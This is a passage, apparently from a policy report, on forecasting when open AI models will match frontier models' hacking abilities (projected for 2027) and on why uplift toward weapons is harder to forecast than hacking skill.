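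The NCSC has already used AISI's finding that open models trail by four to six months to forecast that hacking ability comparable to that of the latest models would probably reach open models during 2027. That lag gives a date between January and March 2027 if counted from the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or between March and May if counted from GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An open model that solves Zero Energy would confirm the forecast, and AISI could run that test as each new model comes out.

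Neither method works as well for weapons as for hacking. There is no equivalent of the hacking time horizon for laboratory work, and trials with people are too slow to produce one easily. Developers had released better models by the time researchers finished analyzing the summer 2025 trial. Fitting a trend would require repeating the same trial with each generation of models. Until then, forecasters can predict when written advice will improve much more confidently than they can predict when it will lead to a working weapon.
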